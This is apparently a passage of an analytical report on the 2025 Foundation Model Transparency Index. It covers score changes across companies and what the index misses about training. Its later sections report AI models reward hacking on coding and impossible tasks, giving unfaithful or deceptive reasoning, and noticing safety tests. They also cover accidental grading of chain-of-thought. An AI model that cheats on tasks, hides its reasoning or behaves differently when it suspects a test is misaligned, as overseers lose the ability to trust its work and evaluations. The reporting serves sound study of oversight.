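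Midjourney and Mistral earned no points in the whole upstream domain. xAI's scores here must be zero because its published percentages for other subdomains already account for all 14 of its points. The last row is an inference from Wan and colleagues' statement that "roughly half" of the 13 companies disclose stages and objectives. Six companies scored zero, so at most seven can have passed. If six or seven passed, at least four of these five must be among them.

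The next sentence of their paper names Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a way that could mean these companies disclosed their stages and objectives. The individual reports show that they didn't, so Wan and colleagues probably meant them as examples of the decline they had just described.

Five companies released the weights of their flagship models, but only IBM also released training code. IBM describes it as an open-source version of the code it used for pretraining. It also supports fine-tuning through a public library. Outsiders could use these to train a similar model, but they would need their own data and would not have IBM's reward signal.

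### Training facts scored elsewhere

Some of the indicators most relevant to a model's behaviour are in the model domain. For one of them, a company must disclose which capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training. The sample answer lists coding, retrieving accurate information, languages other than English, and using tools. Seven companies earned this point.

Small differences in wording can decide whether a company earns the point for disclosing which capabilities it optimises for in post-training. Meta earned it by writing that its models "are also optimized for visual recognition, image reasoning, captioning". OpenAI wrote that o3 pushes the frontier in coding, mathematics, science and visual perception, but the scorers withheld the point because this did not disclose which capabilities OpenAI had optimised for. The distinction is fair, since a model can be good at something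 its developer never targeted. Anthropic pointed to its published constitution, the principles it uses in fine-tuning, but the scorers wanted a list of capabilities and did not award the point.

Another indicator covers post-training mitigations, the steps a company takes at that stage to make harmful behaviour less likely or less severe. Eight companies earned this point, though some answers were much more useful than others. IBM earned it with one sentence saying it addresses safety risks during supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic's evidence runs to several hundred words and includes some of the most revealing facts about training in its report. Anthropic had used special reinforcement learning to help the model resist prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or file to take control of the model. It had also mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained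 harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). In another case, it found that its ordinary training did little to penalise a problem behaviour, and it added a targeted fix only very late.

Yes-or-no scoring gives each company one point. Readers who look only at the methods subdomain would miss these facts and conclude that Anthropic disclosed nothing about how it trained Claude 4.

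A company can earn another point by matching its mitigations to particular risks, and five companies did. It can earn one more by showing how well the mitigations work, which requires publishing risk evaluations from before and after they were applied. In the sample answer, attempts to make the model produce misinformation succeed 80% of the time before mitigation and 2% after. Such results would be among the most useful disclosures in the index, because they connect a training decision to a change in behaviour.

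Only three companies earned the efficacy point, and IBM's is doubtful. IBM explained that it does not measure risk before mitigation because the model is a base model at that stage and the standard tests don't suit it. The notes make an exception for a company that reports it does not mitigate risk in this way. IBM does mitigate risk in post-training and had not measured the effect, but the scorers accepted its explanation. Wan and colleagues count IBM, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that disclose evaluations of their mitigations' efficacy.

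Anthropic published comparisons, but some of them measure something other than training. One compares Claude Opus 4 with and without its stricter deployment safeguards, which raised the share of harmless responses to prohibited requests to 98.76%. The improvement came from blocking harmful answers to biology questions, which Anthropic does with separate models that monitor Claude's inputs and outputs. The figure is useful for assessing the product, but it doesn't show that training made the model itself less likely to comply with such requests.

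The last of these indicators, model dependencies, requires a company to name any model from which its flagship derives and the method it used, or to state that the flagship derives from no other model. Seven companies earned the point. Meta disclosed that it had distilled Llama 4 from a larger model, Behemoth, meaning it trained the smaller models to imitate the larger one. Anthropic earned the point by stating that it develops Claude independently of other frontier models. OpenAI disclosed nothing about o3's dependencies.

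Dependencies matter for conduct because a model can pick up habits as well as knowledge from the model it imitates. What counts as a dependency is not always clear. IBM answered that it trains from scratch and that Granite derives from no other model, but its answer on synthetic data names Mistral's Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 among the models that generated training data. DeepSeek acknowledged that web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its base model may have learned from those models indirectly. Readers therefore need to check the dependencies and synthetic data answers together.

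### How the wording has changed since 2023

The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same indicators, and the team rewrote most of them for 2025. Some of the training indicators became stricter and others looser.

| Topic | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages and objectives | Description of each stage and what it does | Largely the same | Little change |
| Capabilities | Any clear description of several, even if incomplete | List of those optimised in post-training | Stricter |
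| Mitigations | Description and demonstration | Complete list, matched to risks | Stricter on paper |
| Data sources | All sources | Five largest of each kind | Easier |
| Data size | One significant figure for each type of data | The same, counting only data used in training | Slightly stricter |
| Compute | Less clear division between the final run and other work | Separate figures for the final run and the whole project | More detail |

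The capabilities indicator changed the most. Wan and colleagues explain that under the old wording, a company could earn the point with a disclosure too broad to be useful, such as saying that its language model can generate text. OpenAI's list of areas where o3 excels would very likely have earned the point in 2024.

The requirement for data size changed little between 2024 and 2025. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the company earned the point by answering "2.5 trillion tokens". The notes required the same precision in both years, but the 2025 notes add that the figure must exclude data the company collected but didn't use, or used only for testing.

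After companies disclosed nothing on some topics, the team limited its questions about data to the five largest sources, a change it discussed with the companies. It also added indicators on synthetic data, which had become a larger part of post-training but was missing from the older set. The 2025 set's new requirements for code are meant to help outsiders reproduce a model's development.

Wan and colleagues describe the methods subdomain as largely unchanged, yet they report that fewer companies disclosed their stages and objectives in 2025 than in earlier editions. Stricter wording therefore can't explain much of the drop, but the different set of companies may explain some of it.

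## How have scores changed since 2023, and was the 2025 fall real?

The average score on the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The top score rose each year, from 54 for Meta in 2023 to 85 for the BigCode project and its partners in 2024 and 95 for IBM in 2025.

Almost two-thirds of the 2025 fall happened because the team scored a different set of companies. Changes to the indicators could explain much of the rest. But some companies clearly disclosed less than before. Meta had earned points for describing how it trained Llama 2, but it did not disclose the stages or objectives of Llama 4's training.

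The table gives the totals for every company that the team scored in 2025 or in more than one edition.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
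| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | – |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | – |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | – |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | – |
| Hugging Face and partners | 53 | 85 | – | – |
| Stability AI | 47 | 58 | – | – |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 | −17 |

Cohere and Inflection appeared only in 2023, and Adept, Aleph Alpha and Microsoft only in 2024. The 2025 totals for DeepSeek and Alibaba come from the project's results page, by Bommasani and colleagues. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 in one passage of their paper, but 46 and 31 in their comparisons with earlier editions. Only the second pair produces the published average of 40.69. The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, a separate annual report on the whole field, repeats the 2025 scores without updating them.

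The order of the companies has changed a great deal. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. OpenAI led Anthropic by 12 points in 2023 and trailed it by 11 in 2025. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic earned every point OpenAI did in 2025 except two, which covered the terms of OpenAI's reward scheme for people who report flaws and its policy on deleting user data.

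### Data, compute and training methods

Most information about training falls in the upstream domain, where scores were lowest in every edition. In 2025, companies earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, with a median of 6. IBM earned all 34, and without it the average drops to about 7. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three points each, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

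The next table gives the share of available points that companies earned. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Bommasani and colleagues' papers for those years.

| Domain or topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream domain | 22.5% | 46% | 27% |
| Model domain | 43% | 61% | 46% |
| Downstream domain | 45% | 65% | 49% |
| Data | 20% | 34% | 31% for acquisition, 15% for properties |
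| Data labour | 17% | 50% | now part of data acquisition |
| Compute | 17% | 51% | 26% |
| Methods | 48% | 75% (eight companies only) | 33–38% (estimated) |

Scores in all three domains rose and fell together, ending slightly above where they started. The upstream domain had both the largest rise and the largest fall.

Bommasani and colleagues report how methods scores changed for the eight companies in both the 2023 and 2024 editions. Adding those changes to the 2023 scores gives 75% for 2024, up from 59% for the same companies. The 2025 estimate assumes that six or seven companies earned the points for training stages and objectives, and it includes IBM's point for releasing code. The three columns don't measure quite the same thing, because the 2023 and 2024 editions had no indicator for releasing training code and instead covered the software frameworks and other dependencies used in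 training.

Compute disclosures in 2025 came mainly from IBM and Writer, which each earned all nine compute points. Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, which Wan and colleagues consider easy to disclose, and Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI earned no other compute points. Apart from points for naming a provider, the 11 companies other than IBM and Writer earned only five compute points in total. DeepSeek earned three, and AI21 Labs and Meta earned one each. Meta earned its point for estimating that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Wan and colleagues also note that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most of it.

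Eight companies earned none of the five points for data properties such as size and language. Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed the size of their training data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although the press has reported many licensing deals between AI companies and publishers.

### The effect of changing the list of companies

The five companies that left the index between 2024 and 2025 (the BigCode group, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and Adept) had averaged 62.6 in 2024. The four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025. This turnover would have lowered the overall average even if no company had changed what it disclosed.

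A constant panel removes this effect. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of 6.1 points. The rest of the headline fall comes from the companies outside the panel:

| Source of the fall | Points |
|---|---|
| The nine companies in both editions scored lower | 6.1 |
| The five companies that left had raised the 2024 average | 2.6 |
| The four companies that joined lowered the 2025 average | 8.5 |
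| Total (57.9 to 40.7) | 17.2 |

By contrast, changes to the list of companies explain little of the rise in 2024. The eight companies in both of the first two editions gained 18.9 points on average, close to the 20.9-point rise in the overall average. However, the companies offered new information once the team let them write their own reports.

Six companies appear in every edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025, so they kept about 40% of their 2024 gain. AI21 Labs and Amazon, which started with very low scores, account for all of that remaining gain. The other four companies' average rose from 44.5 in 2023 to 51.8 in 2024, then fell to 38.3 in 2025, below its 2023 level.

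Seven of the nine companies in the panel scored lower in 2025, and the median fell from 55 to 41, more than twice as far as the average. The average fell by only 6.1 points because IBM and Writer made large gains. Without those two companies, it would have fallen by 14.6 points.

IBM and Writer sell mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues put AI21 Labs and Amazon in the same category because they offer developers access to their models but have no consumer app. The average score of these four companies rose from 59 to 68, while the average for the other five in the panel (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI) fell from 52.4 to 34.2. Someone choosing a model for a company might conclude that transparency was improving, even though scores fell steeply for the makers of the best-known chatbots.

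Comparing the same nine companies across years controls only for which companies are scored. The team also changed most of the indicators, every company had a new flagship model, and two of the nine stopped writing their own reports. Rescoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators would show how much the change in indicators affected the scores, but Wan and colleagues do not report doing this.

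### Company-written and team-written reports

All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024. In 2025 seven did so again, and the team wrote the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. The average for those seven fell only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1, but five of them scored lower and the median fell by 15 points. The small change in the average again depends on IBM and Writer.

Mistral's 37-point drop is the largest in the panel and the hardest to interpret. It lost all 15 of its upstream points. In 2024, Mistral was one of three developers that reported using no data workers from outside their own organisation. The averages that Bommasani and colleagues published imply that each of the three earned all seven points for data labour this way. Nearly half of Mistral's lost upstream points therefore probably came from one short statement, and Mistral had no 2025 report in which to repeat it.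 Its flagship also changed from Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, to Mistral Medium 3, whose weights it keeps private. Mistral lost the point for open weights because of that change, which may also have made it less willing to discuss the model's training.

Anthropic, which discussed its draft report with the team, lost only five points in 2025. Of the six companies scored in every edition, it is the only one whose information the team gathered itself in both 2023 and 2025. Its score rose from 36 to 46 between those editions, though the indicators were largely different.

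Among all 13 companies in 2025, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the others averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations. A company can report facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff. Companies that decline to write a report may also be less open in general.

Both explanations are probably partly true. For 59% of the upstream indicators, at least one company-written report earned the point but no team-written report did, compared with 17% in the model domain and 22% downstream. This fits the first explanation, since facts about data and computing power are often private. But it also fits the second, since several of the companies that declined to write their own reports publish very little.

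To test the second explanation, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators for things that a company must make public to earn the point, such as model weights, code and terms of use, which the team could find without help. Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of the six points on average, and the others earned 3.5. Every company earned two of the six, for its terms of use and its change log. On the remaining four, companies that wrote reports averaged 2.6 points and the others averaged 1.5, or 58% as many. Across the whole index, companies without their own reports earned 46% as many points as the rest. Much of the gap in total scores may therefore reflect how open the companies already were, though four indicators are not many to go on.

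Scores also depended on how much effort companies put into the process. AI21 Labs gained 19 points, more than any other company, by discussing its draft scores with the index team. Without those discussions, it would have scored 47 in 2025, close to Anthropic's score. Two equally secretive companies could get quite different totals if only one had staff with time to respond to the team.

### New indicators, stricter scoring and new models

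In 2025 the team kept only nine of the earlier 100 indicators unchanged. It created 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old indicators, and wrote 55 new ones. A company's 2024 and 2025 scores therefore come from two largely different tests.

Not all of the changes made points harder to earn. Many questions about data became narrower, and companies had sample answers to follow. IBM gained 12 points upstream, 6 in the model domain and 13 downstream. Its total of 95 shows that a company could meet nearly all of the new criteria, although no other company earned six of those points.

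In the model domain, though, the new indicators clearly lowered scores. Companies earned 89% of the available points for capabilities in 2024. The team then replaced two lenient indicators with a stricter one and added another, which no company met, for overlap between training data and test questions. The average fell to 40% in 2025. Companies also earned 89% in 2024 for disclosing basic facts about the model, which had six separate indicators. In 2025 the team combined several of these into one all-or-nothing indicator, and companies earned 38% in the subdomain that replaced the old one.

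It is quite possible that the panel's average would not have fallen under the old indicators. In 2024 the average company earned about 9.8 of the 11 points for capabilities and basic model facts. In 2025 the nine companies in the panel averaged about 3.3 of the eight points in the corresponding subdomains. That loss of 6.5 points is slightly larger than the panel's entire fall of 6.1. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 figure covers all 14 companies and the team moved some points to other topics.

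Harder indicators don't explain the whole fall, because scores moved differently from topic to topic. The share of points that companies earned for their usage policies rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024 and 69% in 2025. The share for compute halved between 2024 and 2025, although Wan and colleagues describe the compute indicators as largely the same. Some of that decline comes from the four new companies, which earned only 6 of their 36 compute points. But the nine companies in the panel also earned just 30% of theirs, compared with an average of 51% for all companies in 2024.

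The scorers may also have become stricter. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues described their approach as generous because they "usually rounded up" when a disclosure deserved about half a point. They suggested that future editions might do the opposite. If they did so in 2025, a company could have lost a point for an answer that would have passed in 2024. The published agreement rates wouldn't show such a change, because they only compare two people scoring the same edition.

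The scores are also harder to compare because the models changed. OpenAI's flagship went from GPT-4 to o3, Meta's from Llama 2 to Llama 4 and Google's from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 2.5. AI21 Labs and IBM, whose 2024 flagships were available only through their own services, were scored on open-weight models in 2025. A lower score might mean that a company had become more secretive in general, or only that it had documented the newer model less thoroughly.

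The changes from 2023 to 2024 are easier to interpret for AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI, because each company's flagship model and the indicators stayed the same. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1. These gains came from what the companies wrote about their models and from the switch to company-written reports.

### Training details that companies stopped publishing

The best evidence that transparency really declined comes from Wan and colleagues, who compared what the same companies disclosed on the same topics in different years and found several cases where information had disappeared. The table lists the cases that concern training.

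| Company | Topic | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Data size | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not disclosed |
| AI21 Labs | Training compute | 6 × 10²³ FLOPs | Not disclosed |
| AI21 Labs | Energy for training | 570,000–760,000 kWh | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI | Compute provider | Microsoft Azure | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | Nvidia H100 chips, number not disclosed |
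| Meta | Training stages and objectives | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Meta | Instructions for people creating data | Disclosed | Not disclosed |

AI21 Labs had the third-highest score in 2025, 66, even though it had stopped disclosing some basic facts. In 2024 it disclosed its carbon emissions, but in 2025 it wrote instead that its compute providers run sustainability programmes. It kept its point for disclosing hardware but gave less detail. It had listed 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips for Jurassic-2, but for Jamba it reported about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia.

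OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, but this makes little difference to anyone trying to understand how o3 behaves. It also gave less detail about how it enforces its usage policies. For GPT-4, it had described human reviewers, automated detection, warnings and bans. The o3 system card mentions only that the model can refuse to generate an image if a request may break the rules.

Meta lost the point for hardware because the indicator required both the type of hardware and the amount. It disclosed that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million chip-hours, but not how many chips it used. The same total could mean 16,000 chips for 19 days or 4,000 chips for 77 days. Chip-hours are still more useful than a chip count for estimating how much computing power went into the model.

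The other information Meta stopped disclosing matters more for understanding how a model behaves. Without the instructions Meta gave to the people creating its data, outsiders can't tell what behaviour those people were supposed to reward. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 also listed categories of harmful behaviour that the company tried to prevent, including criminal activity and unqualified medical advice. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and disclosed nothing similar elsewhere.

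The decline that Wan and colleagues report in disclosure of training stages and objectives is hard to see when 2025 is compared with 2023. Six of the ten companies disclosed their stages in 2023 and five disclosed their objectives, compared with roughly half of all companies in 2025. The list of companies disclosing them changed more, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI earning both points in 2023 and neither in 2025.

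How much of this was a real loss varies among the three companies. Meta's loss is the clearest, because it disclosed nothing on either topic in its 2025 report. Anthropic published a short description of Claude 4's training. The scorers rejected it as incomplete, but it might well have passed under the more generous approach of earlier years.

OpenAI earned both points for GPT-4 in 2023, even though it withheld the training method from its technical report, so the scorers must have accepted quite a general description. OpenAI may have published little on the subject in both 2023 and 2025, and faced a higher standard in 2025.

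### How open-weight developers split

Meta's decline also weakened the link between releasing a model's weights and disclosing how it was made. In 2023, the three open-weight developers earned 53% of upstream points on average, while the other companies earned 9%. By 2024, the gap in total scores had narrowed, and the median open-weight developer scored 5.5 points higher than the median closed one.

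In 2025 the five open-weight developers averaged 50.0 and the eight closed ones averaged 34.9. Most of that gap comes from IBM. Without IBM, the open-weight average drops to 38.8. The open-weight median was 32 with IBM included, below the closed group's median of 37.

Of the five, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 80.5, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 29.7. (Wan and colleagues give averages of 82.5 and 25.3 in one passage, which don't match the individual scores.) The low-scoring group is arguably more important because Wan and colleagues consider its members the three most prominent open-weight developers of 2025. Anyone can download their models, but the companies disclose little about the data used to build them and even less about how people use them.

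The low-scoring companies still differ in how much they disclose about training. DeepSeek and Alibaba got the same result on 88 of the 100 indicators, but DeepSeek earned four points for compute and Alibaba earned one. DeepSeek also earned both points for training stages and objectives, which Meta did not. Its weakest domain was downstream, where it earned nothing for usage data, impact, monitoring or safeguards. It earned at least 11 upstream points, more than the average company and several times as many as OpenAI, even though OpenAI finished three points ahead overall.

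## What does the index miss about training that shapes a model's aims?

The index awards most of its points for disclosing training to facts about data and computing power. These reveal little about which behaviour a developer rewarded, or whether the model learned to hide its mistakes. An outsider would need answers to at least five other questions to judge either, and none of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition covers any of them directly.

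The table lists the nearest indicators, with scores for Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. The o3 scores come from Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

| Question | Nearest indicators | Claude 4 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what supplied the reward signal, and for which conduct? | Instructions for data workers | 0 | 0 |
| | Model behaviour policy | 1 | 1 |
| Did the developer train on the model's written reasoning? | Intermediate tokens | 1 | 1 |
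| Did the model exploit flaws in its training tasks, and what did the developer do? | Post-training mitigations | 1 | 1 |
| Did the developer add or remove text about how AI systems behave? | Purpose of synthetic data | 0 | 0 |
| | Purpose of data processing | 0 | 0 |
| Did the developer train on material resembling its safety tests? | Train-test overlap | 0 | 0 |

The two companies have identical scores here, although Anthropic published far more than OpenAI about some of these subjects.

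### The source of the reward

A full account of the reward would list every grader used in reinforcement learning, whether a person, a model or an automatic test, and describe what each one scored highly.

The indicator on instructions for data workers covers part of this training, but a company only has to give the instructions for its five largest sources of human-generated data. A small set of safety comparisons could fall outside those five, and the rules for AI graders and the tests that score code and mathematics would too. The synthetic data indicator covers data that a model generated, so a company could plausibly leave out a model that only gave grades.

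A company earns the point for the model behaviour policy indicator, which is in the downstream domain, by disclosing at least two of three things: what its model may do, what it may do only within limits, and what it must not do. OpenAI earned it with its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, models should express uncertainty when appropriate. But a company can earn the point without explaining whether it trained on such a policy or how its graders applied it. If graders preferred confident answers, a model could learn to sound sure of itself even if the policy required it to express uncertainty.

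Anthropic's evidence for the same point is more useful than the rules require, because it describes how the company used its constitution in training. In the supervised phase, the model critiqued and revised its own answers, using one principle each time. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model was also the grader, using a principle to judge which output was better. Readers can look up the principles it applied.

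Stanford CRFM credits this passage only as a statement of what Claude may and may not do. The team had questioned whether Anthropic's older descriptions of training applied to Claude 4, but it did not question whether the constitution did. These decisions are consistent, because a behaviour policy can apply to a model however the company trained it. But readers still can't be sure that this account of the reward describes Claude 4.

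Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, is slightly more explicit. Anthropic writes that post-training included reinforcement learning from both human and AI feedback. The passage doesn't explain which parts of the model's behavior came from each kind of feedback.

### Showing reasoning and training on it

The clearest mismatch concerns the chain of thought. Intermediate tokens are the text a model produces before its final answer, including its written reasoning. A company earns the point by giving users this text or a summary of it, or by explaining why it does neither. In the sample answer, the company withholds most of the reasoning so that nobody can use it to train a copy of the model, and shows it only to a few researchers under a confidentiality agreement.

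Anthropic and OpenAI both earned the point, though they handled their models' reasoning differently. Claude 4 showed users its reasoning in full about 95% of the time and otherwise gave a summary written by a smaller model. OpenAI offered summaries of o3's reasoning and explained that it did not want "an unaligned chain of thought" directly visible to users.

Knowing whether a developer shows users the model's reasoning, or explains why it doesn't, is not enough to tell whether it rewarded the model for how that reasoning looked. A company that penalises incriminating reasoning throughout training and then shows users every word would earn the point, though the text may lack the very signs of misbehaviour a reader would look for. A company that never lets a grader see the reasoning, but hides it from users without giving a reason, would earn nothing, even though its safety staff would have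 more trustworthy text to monitor.

Something like the first situation may have happened with Claude Opus 4, one of the two Claude 4 models. Redwood Research reports that Anthropic exposed the model's reasoning to oversight during training, apparently because of a miscommunication. That doesn't show that the model learned to conceal anything, and the scorers applied their rule correctly. But someone reading Claude 4's reasoning would want to know about the exposure at least as much as how often Anthropic shortened the text.

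Showing reasoning to users can even give a developer a motive to train it, since text that customers will read has to be polite, accurate and free of banned content. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, reports that the company put no direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, to avoid teaching the models to hide misbehaviour. It warns that the reasoning might therefore contain false statements or language that doesn't meet OpenAI's safety standards, and that developers should filter or summarise it before showing it to users. The index accepts summaries and explanations, so it puts little pressure on companies to clean up the reasoning.

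OpenAI was less clear about o3. Its description includes the phrase "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought", which could mean that the reward depended on the final answer or on the reasoning itself. OpenAI used similar techniques for gpt-oss, so a reward for the answer seems more likely. Its description of GPT-5 was similarly general, saying that its models learn through training to "refine their thinking process".

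### What developers have published about training on reasoning

Anthropic says that reinforcement learning for Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 included no rewards or penalties based on the content of the models' reasoning. However, some supervised data from earlier in Opus 4.5's training contained reasoning written by previous models. If those models included Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.5 could have picked up some effects of Opus 4's earlier exposure.

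Anthropic added this paragraph on 5 December 2025, at least 11 days after publishing the card, and described it as clarifying an existing practice. Anyone who took the original omission to mean that Anthropic graded the reasoning would have been wrong.

The card also describes a test for hidden content in the reasoning. Anthropic fine-tuned one copy of the base model on 11,000 mathematics transcripts containing reasoning from an earlier version of Opus 4.5, and another on the same transcripts with the reasoning paraphrased by an older model. If the original wording had contained a useful code, paraphrasing should have destroyed most of it and made the second model worse, but the two did about equally well on competition mathematics. The test can't detect thoughts that the model never wrote down, but it gives some evidence that the text means what it appears to mean. The index has no indicator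 that specifically credits Anthropic for this test or for the statement about rewards.

Such a statement is reliable only if the developer knows what its systems did. The error described earlier, which exposed some of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning, had also gone unnoticed in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research describes a separate error that exposed reasoning in a smaller number of episodes, mostly near the end of Opus 4.6's training. If the index had covered this subject, Anthropic could have earned a point for Opus 4.6 with an honest but wrong answer.

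OpenAI has made similar mistakes. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* discloses that the company had accidentally graded some models' reasoning, though not GPT-5.5's. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still aims to avoid grading reasoning during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judges that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

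The separate experiment that Google described in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon doesn't show how the company trained Argon itself. DeepSeek was more direct about R1, disclosing that it had checked the model's reasoning for harmful content during training. That check makes R1's reasoning less useful for catching misbehavior, but the disclosure lets readers take this into account.

### Cheating on training tasks

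In the two-sentence sample answer for the post-training mitigations point, the company states that it uses only supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback to address risks. A developer could truthfully give the same answer and earn the point even if its model had spent much of its training tampering with tests.

OpenAI earned the point for o3 by training the model to put system instructions ahead of users' requests, to refuse to identify people in images, and to refuse dangerous biology requests. None of these three measures addresses cheating on tasks.

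Anthropic's evidence for Claude 4 covers reward hacking and describes improvements to the company's monitoring, training environments and evaluations. In the published report, the note "doesn't really count" appears beside monitoring and evaluations, presumably because neither changes the model. But an outsider judging what the model learned would want to know how closely Anthropic watched for cheating, as well as what it fixed.

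Anthropic's list also left out inoculation prompting, which the company says in the Opus 4.5 card it has used since it trained Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. In training tasks where the model might cheat, Anthropic tells it that exploiting the task is acceptable there, and hopes that a model which cheats with permission won't learn to break rules more generally. Anthropic used the method in a significant share of its coding environments, including those where cheating was most likely. The method doesn't appear in the evidence for Claude 4's mitigations point, and the scorers had no obvious way of knowing that it was missing.

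The Opus 4.5 card also gives rates of cheating for several models:

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems prone to cheating | 0% | 1% | 6% | 14% |
| Coding problems, checked with hidden tests | 0% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Impossible tasks | 55% | 53% | 30% | 80% |
| Impossible tasks, with an instruction not to cheat | 35% | 20% | 23% | 45% |
| Part of the training data | 1% | 2% | 1% | 10% |

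Despite the zeros, Anthropic had reduced cheating but not eliminated it. Anthropic took those coding problems from its own training tasks, choosing ones on which earlier models had often cheated. When a task was impossible and the only honest course was to give up, Opus 4.5 cheated more than half the time. It still cheated 35% of the time when explicitly told not to, more often than Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

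Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarise and rate several hundred thousand transcripts from training. On roughly 1% of the science and technical questions, the reasoning of the model being trained was unfaithful or deceptive. Typically, the model confidently reasoned to one answer and then submitted another. Anthropic thinks it had most likely recognised the problem and gave the correct answer from memory. In those cases the written reasoning did not explain the answer, which matters for anyone who relies on such reasoning.

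### Text about AI in the training data

Pretraining text can include novels and research papers in which AI systems deceive their makers. A developer might remove such text or add documents in which AI systems behave well. Outsiders can't study whether either step affects a commercial model unless they know what the developer did.

The index's two indicators on the purposes of data processing and synthetic data would rarely reveal training that shapes a model's aims. For data processing, the examples of acceptable purposes include removing low-quality, personal, copyrighted or toxic data. For synthetic data, a company can answer that it generated examples for instruction tuning, and only its five largest sources count.

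The breakdown of the data by subject wouldn't reveal it either. A million stories about trustworthy AI systems, each 1,000 tokens long, would make up only 0.01% of a 10-trillion-token training set, so a developer could omit them from the breakdown and still earn that point.

OpenAI describes some of its filtering, but for other subjects. For gpt-oss, it removed hazardous biological knowledge from the pretraining data with filters it had built for GPT-4o. For GPT-5, it says it reduced personal information and screened out explicit material. Anthropic comes closer in its account of Opus 4.5's post-training. It added examples in which a user has a problem that unethical behaviour would conveniently solve, to teach the model to reason about such requests and respond appropriately.

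### Training on material like the safety tests

The train-test overlap indicator requires a company to report how much of each capability test also appeared in its training data. In the sample answer, the overlap ranges from 1.6% for a coding test to 9% for a tool-use test. A company could earn the point even if it trained its model on the tests it uses to judge honesty.

Anthropic has since published at least one fact of the kind this indicator covers. It corrected the Opus 4.5 card to disclose that it had trained the model on a mix of the public training and test questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. The published scores came from separate questions that it had not used in training.

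Applying the same indicator to safety tests would not be enough, because the sample answer measures overlap by looking for matching runs of words. A developer can train a model on invented scenarios that closely resemble its safety tests without repeating a sentence from them. The model might then behave well on the tests because it recognises that kind of scenario, and behave differently elsewhere.

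Anthropic writes in the Opus 4.5 card that, unlike Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 was never trained on prompts resembling "honeypots", safety tests that give a model an apparent opportunity to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 had often remarked that it was being tested, and did so more as training went on. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the kinds of training data and tasks that it suspected of making this worse.

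The change seemed to work at first. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. But the remarks became more common as training continued, and the final model made them about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suspects that teaching the model to think about the motives behind users' requests had also taught it to consider whether a request was a test.

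Anthropic then weakened the model's internal patterns associated with being tested, to see whether it would behave worse. Misbehaviour rose only slightly, and weakening random patterns sometimes had a similar effect. This is modest evidence that Opus 4.5's good behaviour was not merely a response to signs that it was being tested. Readers can judge the final test results much better with this information, but Anthropic could omit it from an index report without losing a point.

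### High scorers and low scorers

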